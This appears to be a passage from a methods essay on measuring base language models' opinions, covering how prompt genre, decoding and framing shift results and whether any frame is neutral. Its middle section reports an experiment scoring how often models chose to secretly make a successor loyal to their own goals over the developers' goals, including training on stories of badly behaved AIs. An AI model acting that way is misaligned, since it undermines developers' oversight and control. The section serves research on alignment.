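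The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can change the conclusion. When Mistral 7B reasoned first and Libovický sampled its answers, their mean squared distance from the average American answers was 0.022, on scales running from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding it was 0.188. The distance between Germany and Iran was 0.069, so the same model's answers were either fairly close to the American average or further from it than German answers were from Iranian ones. Libovický recommends dozens of samples, which is why the design above draws 25 continuations per prompt instead of using only the most likely one.

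Libovický then calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated across runs, and compared these correlations with those among real respondents. The sampled Mistral answers had come very close to the American averages, but their correlations were 1.62 away from the American ones, while the countries in the study were only 0.64 to 0.95 from each other. Mistral's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

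A genre could likewise leave the average answer unchanged but change which opinions occur together. To detect this, the researcher has to test each item separately and also put several items in one document, keeping the model's earlier answers in the text while it answers later items. In a forum thread, the same username has to answer every item. Otherwise the correlations will describe a community in the thread but an individual in the other documents.

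## Whether any genre is a neutral default

Suppose a careful experiment finds that a base model agrees with the item about rich and poor 60% of the time in survey records and 70% in forum threads. A researcher who wants a single figure for the model has to choose between them. A *neutral default* would settle the choice, because it is a genre whose result the researcher could report as the model's position without naming the genre.

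### Three meanings of "neutral"

Researchers mean different things when they call a prompt neutral. One meaning is that the frame adds no information about the author. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses the word for a system prompt that assigns no persona and only asks for "A" or "B", and contrasts it with one that asks how an average American survey respondent would answer.

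"Neutral" can also mean that the frame represents the training data, as a random sample represents a population, or that it favours no answer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) comes close to the last meaning. It gives base and instruction-tuned models unfinished sentences, and checks that control models complete them harmlessly, to make sure the sentences themselves don't cause the bad behaviour under study.

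A frame can be neutral in one of these ways and not in another:

| Frame | Adds no information about the author | Represents the training data | Favours no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and lettered options alone | Nearly | No, few documents look like this | Not if the model prefers "A" |
| Personal blog | No | Better than most single formats | No, bloggers have opinions |
| List of letters drawn at random | No, it implies a lottery | No | Yes |

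An even split over the options is a poor sign of neutrality, because a model that doesn't understand the question also produces one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on data with most text about AI removed. When addressed as an AI, it answered personality questions closer to chance than their other models did. They attributed this to "a neutral prior" for ordinary traits, but to the model's poor understanding for traits such as narcissism.

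### The item on its own

If every added word is a clue about the author, the obvious remedy is to give the model only the statement and its four options.

A survey item presented without any framing is still a document the model has to continue, and it looks most like a blank questionnaire. Adding "Answer:" to make the model choose a lettered option turns it into an exam, like the prompt Santurkar and colleagues used to measure "default" opinions. The item's wording also suggests a poll, since pollsters use phrases like "the government should do more to".

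Prompts that researchers describe as having no context usually have some. Grief-Albert and colleagues call their base-model prompt "unconditioned" when it gives no demographic group. That prompt leaves out the participant's politics, but it still indicates the kind of document by labeling the speakers as an interviewer and a participant. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment with post-trained models, the "neutral" version behaved like another framing.

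### The most common genre

Web text is too mixed for the opinions a model expresses in any one genre to count as its usual position. They could reasonably be described that way if the model had learned almost entirely from that genre. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Personal blogs had the largest share of tokens (22.9%), followed by product pages (11.5%), news articles (9.0%) and comment sections, including discussion forums (8.3%). If the most common format were the default, it would be the personal blog, even though 77% of the text is in other formats, none of which is a survey record or an exam.

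Even the most common genre depends on how one counts and categorizes documents. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) applied the same classification to 15 million documents from another web corpus, but counted documents instead of tokens. News articles came first with 17.4%, ahead of personal blogs with 15.6%. In the earlier token count, splitting personal blogs into two equal categories would put product pages narrowly in front, though a product page is an unlikely place to look for a model's view of inequality. Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to divide up the web.

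Later training changes the proportions again. In the midtraining data for *Olmo 3*, two web crawls supplied only 27.5% of the tokens.

### A weighted average over genres

Averaging avoids having to pick one genre. It also has a clear justification, since it follows the same rule as the formula for authors:

p(answer | item) = Σ p(genre | item) × p(answer | item, genre)

With the right weights, the result estimates how the item would be answered in documents like those in the training data. Of the six candidates, this one is the most defensible choice for representing that data.

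Finding the right weights is difficult. Suppose that a model agrees with the item 55% of the time in personal blogs, 70% in comment sections and 30% in knowledge articles such as encyclopedia entries (these figures are invented). The table averages these three numbers in five ways. The top three rows use the formats' real shares from Wettig and colleagues, rescaled to add up to 100%. Two of these rows describe the text that remains after a *quality filter*, a classifier that developers use to select training documents. FineWeb-Edu selects text for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

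| Source of the weights | Personal blog | Comment section | Knowledge article | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus before quality filtering | 66% | 24% | 10% | 56% |
| After FineWeb-Edu | 45% | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| After DCLM-fasttext | 57% | 27% | 15% | 55% |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 52% |
| Only text about the income gap (invented) | 20% | 70% | 10% | 63% |

The average ranges from 46% to 63%, though the model gives the same answers in every row, and in one row the majority disagrees. A researcher who knows which filter the developers used can rule out some of the rows. But the formula uses the weights given the item, as in the bottom row, and finding those would require counting where people write about the income gap. Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't do this.

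Even a correct average may not describe any actual document. The average in the top row is 56%, but someone using this model would find 70% agreement when continuing a comment section and 30% when writing an encyclopedia entry.

### The genre that matches the human data

When a study compares a model with people, it seems fair to question both in the same way. If people soften their answers for an interviewer, the model's answers should come from an interview too. This is the best argument for any of the six candidates, but it applies only when there is a human dataset to match, and the appropriate frame changes with the dataset.

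Matching a survey's procedure is also harder than it sounds. Members of Pew's American Trends Panel, for example, fill in a web form alone, which leaves a row of codes rather than a readable document. Grief-Albert and colleagues used an interview transcript to compare three base models with this panel. For the public as a whole, each model's Wasserstein distance from the panel was between 0.39 and 0.40, compared with 0.55 for an even split. A transcript can therefore work fairly well without matching the procedure, although nobody has compared it with an imitation of the web form. The dates didn't match either, since the panel answered in September 2019 and the models had learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025.

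A frame can look like the original survey and still differ from it. Huang and Lee's formal prompt for chat models presented each person as a record from a 2022 public health survey, but the real answers came from the General Social Survey, which covers many subjects. The prompt also introduced the question about confidence in federal oversight as a statement to agree with.

### The frame with the most valid answers

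A frame that rarely produces an answer can't measure an opinion, so a researcher might try several frames and keep the one with the most valid answers. The rule is objective, and the researcher can apply it without looking at the opinions.

Grief-Albert and colleagues followed this rule when they read label probabilities. They chose the prompts that put the most probability on valid answers, regardless of how well the results fitted the human data. The prompt chosen for base models ended in "My choice is Letter:". With this prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model came closest to the human answers, while the 14-billion-parameter one did barely better than an even split. A model can put high probability on the answer letters even when its choice among them doesn't reflect the content of the options.

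With written answers, the rule can even select a political outlook. These are the percentages of usable answers in the same study's interview transcripts:

| Base model | No description | "Very conservative" participant | "Very liberal" participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 79 | 78 | 82 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 82 | 86 | 90 |

None of the seven conditions produced a higher share of valid answers than the very liberal participant for any model, though Democrats tied for Qwen3. A researcher who always chose the frame with the highest share would report a very liberal person's answers as the model's own. It makes more sense to set a minimum share of valid answers and then use other criteria to choose among the frames that reach it.

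### A dialogue with an AI assistant

Most people encounter language models as assistants. Post-trained models already answer in dialogues, so using dialogues for base models would make the two easier to compare. Some base models have also been trained on this format, since some developers include instructions and replies in midtraining.

For a base model, however, the assistant is one more implied author, and the user in the dialogue is another. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) prompts base models with a plain-text conversation between a user and an assistant that stops at the label "User:", because the aim is to simulate the human. If the final label were "Assistant:", the model would simulate the assistant instead of a member of the public.

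A base model's predictions of what an AI will say should depend on the descriptions of AI in its training text. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

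The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the action against the developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

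| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | Post-trained model, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 45% to 9% (left-hand column of figures), comes from base models that had finished midtraining but had no post-training. The prompt opened with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", set out the situation and two lettered options, and ended with "Answer: (". The researchers used four layouts, each with the options in both orders. These prompts are closer to an exam addressed to an AI than to a dialogue, and the midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the format familiar.

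The experiment is still good evidence against treating an AI speaker as neutral. Adding text about AIs, equal to about 1% of the training data, cut the score to a fifth of its earlier value, even though the ordinary web text remained. The experiment doesn't show how much of this change is specific to the AI character, because the researchers didn't give a human character the same choices. If a fictional civil servant with a chance to deceive an auditor also became more honest, the added documents would have changed more than the model's idea of AI.

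Telling a post-trained model that it is an AI assistant can also change its answers. The system prompt "You are an AI assistant" raised the misalignment score of the post-trained model with ordinary data from 34.9% to 41.0%, but lowered Llama 2 7B's from 44.1% to 29.6%.

### The argument against any neutral default

All six candidates run into trouble, which suggests a more general argument:

1. A base model gives an answer only as the continuation of some text.
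2. That text is evidence about its source.
3. Different sources would answer the item differently.
4. The measured position therefore depends on the text that the researcher supplies.
5. No text has a special claim to bring out the model's own position.
6. So no frame is a neutral default.

The first premise holds, because even an empty prompt usually contains a start-of-document token, and a questionnaire adds at least the item. The second premise is the idea behind the author formula, but the evidence can be weak. For example, a changed respondent number may give the model almost no information.

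The third premise has to be judged item by item. It is probably true for a question about the income gap and false for a question about whether Paris is in France. It also has to hold for the same person in different settings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and adds that behaviour depends on both the persona and the situation.

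Step 4 follows only if the text shifts the weights between sources that disagree about the item, and those shifts don't cancel out. Most of the dispute is about step 5. For example, if someone defined a model's position as its average over the training data, one set of weights would be special. That definition is reasonable, but it is one of several, so readers would need to know which one the researcher used.

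### GPT-3.5 in five formats

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, a post-trained chat model, with questionnaires on personal values such as power, tradition and benevolence, and on cultural values such as individualism. They presented each question as a chat message, a TOML configuration file, Python code, C++ code or LaTeX markup. In another experiment, they kept the chat format and put a Wikipedia paragraph about a musical genre before each question. They repeated everything with 50 orders of the answer options.

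Changing the format significantly shifted all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. The paragraphs shifted nine of the ten personal values and four of the six cultural ones. To see whether the priorities had changed, the researchers correlated the ten personal values in one context with those in another:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Chat and TOML | 0.86 |
| Chat and LaTeX | 0.68 |
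| Chat and Python | 0.31 |
| Chat and C++ | 0.05 |
| Paragraphs on gospel and heavy metal (the largest change between paragraphs) | 0.77 |
| The same people at 20 and at 28 | 0.59 |

In C++, the model may have failed to rank the values rather than ranked them differently. The median correlation between C++ and chat was exactly 0.00, which could happen if the model often gave every value the same score in C++.

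Kovač and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's values changed far more than people's do over years, with a largest shift of 5.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 for people. But the standard deviation for people measures how much they differ from each other, while GPT-3.5's measures how much its answers vary with the order of the options. A half-point shift is 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is one point, but 5 if it is a tenth of a point. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the paragraphs changed the model's priorities less than eight years changed those of young adults.

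They conclude from these results that it is impossible to use a language model "without inducing a perspective". They define a perspective as a context from which the model has to simulate behaviour, including that of a log file or a piece of code. Every use of a model has a context, so this definition makes the claim almost automatically true.

The stronger claim, that every change of context changes the expressed values, goes beyond the researchers' evidence. Some values didn't shift significantly with the paragraphs, and the priorities stayed similar. Each format also had only one template. The six models whose stability they compared were all post-trained. The base model LLaMA 65B appears only in a separate test of whether models adopt values described in the prompt, where it scored at most 0.09 on personal values, compared with 0.68 for GPT-3.5. For base models, the argument rests more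 on how they work than on this experiment.

### When the frame hardly matters

One reply to the argument accepts that every result depends on a frame but denies that this always matters. The author formula makes the point precise. If each kind of author answers the same way in both genres, then

gap between genres ≤ TV(author weights) × (highest agreement rate − lowest agreement rate)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights. In the earlier invented example, this distance was 0.75 between the survey record and the forum thread, and agreement ranged from 0.50 for the answer key to 0.75 for forum regulars. The gap could therefore be at most 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19 percentage points, and was in fact about 12. If agreement had ranged only from 0.95 to 0.99, as it might for a statement that children need sleep, no such change in who answers could have moved the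 result by more than 3 points. The limit doesn't cover label bias.

Some results for base models look this stable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had the base model Olmo 3 7B continue texts about a character called Alex, written as a description, a dialogue or a narrative. A second model scored how evil the continuations were, from 0 to 100. The average score was 1.5 for descriptions, 1.3 for dialogues and 1.9 for narratives.

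All three scores are near the bottom of the scale, though, which leaves little room for them to differ. When the researchers added a pattern associated with evil to the model's internal activity, the score rose by 21.5 points in the dialogue but only 6.7 in the narrative. They adapted the scoring instructions to each genre, which may explain part of this gap. Similar answers on an easy item are therefore weak evidence that genre will not matter on a contested one.

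Irrelevant text can also have a modest effect where the right answer is clear. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated passages to moral dilemmas with an obvious answer and tested models that were probably post-trained. Passages with a neutral tone lowered the probability of the moral choice by 2% to 8%. An effect of that size could overturn a claim that a bare majority of answers favour an action, but not a claim that nearly all do.

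### Choosing a default for a purpose

The other reply is that a default can be useful without being neutral. Countries agreed to measure longitude from Greenwich, although another meridian would have worked. A researcher who wants to predict replies on a forum should use forum threads, and one who wants to replace survey respondents should use the frame that best reproduced real answers on questions set aside for testing. For tracking changes between versions of a model, almost any frame that produces enough valid answers will do, as long as it stays the same. But the versions may respond differently to that frame, so a change in the score might not hold in every genre.

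If researchers choose a default genre for a particular purpose, they should report both with the result, because readers need to know the purpose to judge whether the choice was sensible. Otherwise, a default may stay in use where its original purpose no longer applies, as happened when opinion researchers adopted the exam template from knowledge tests.
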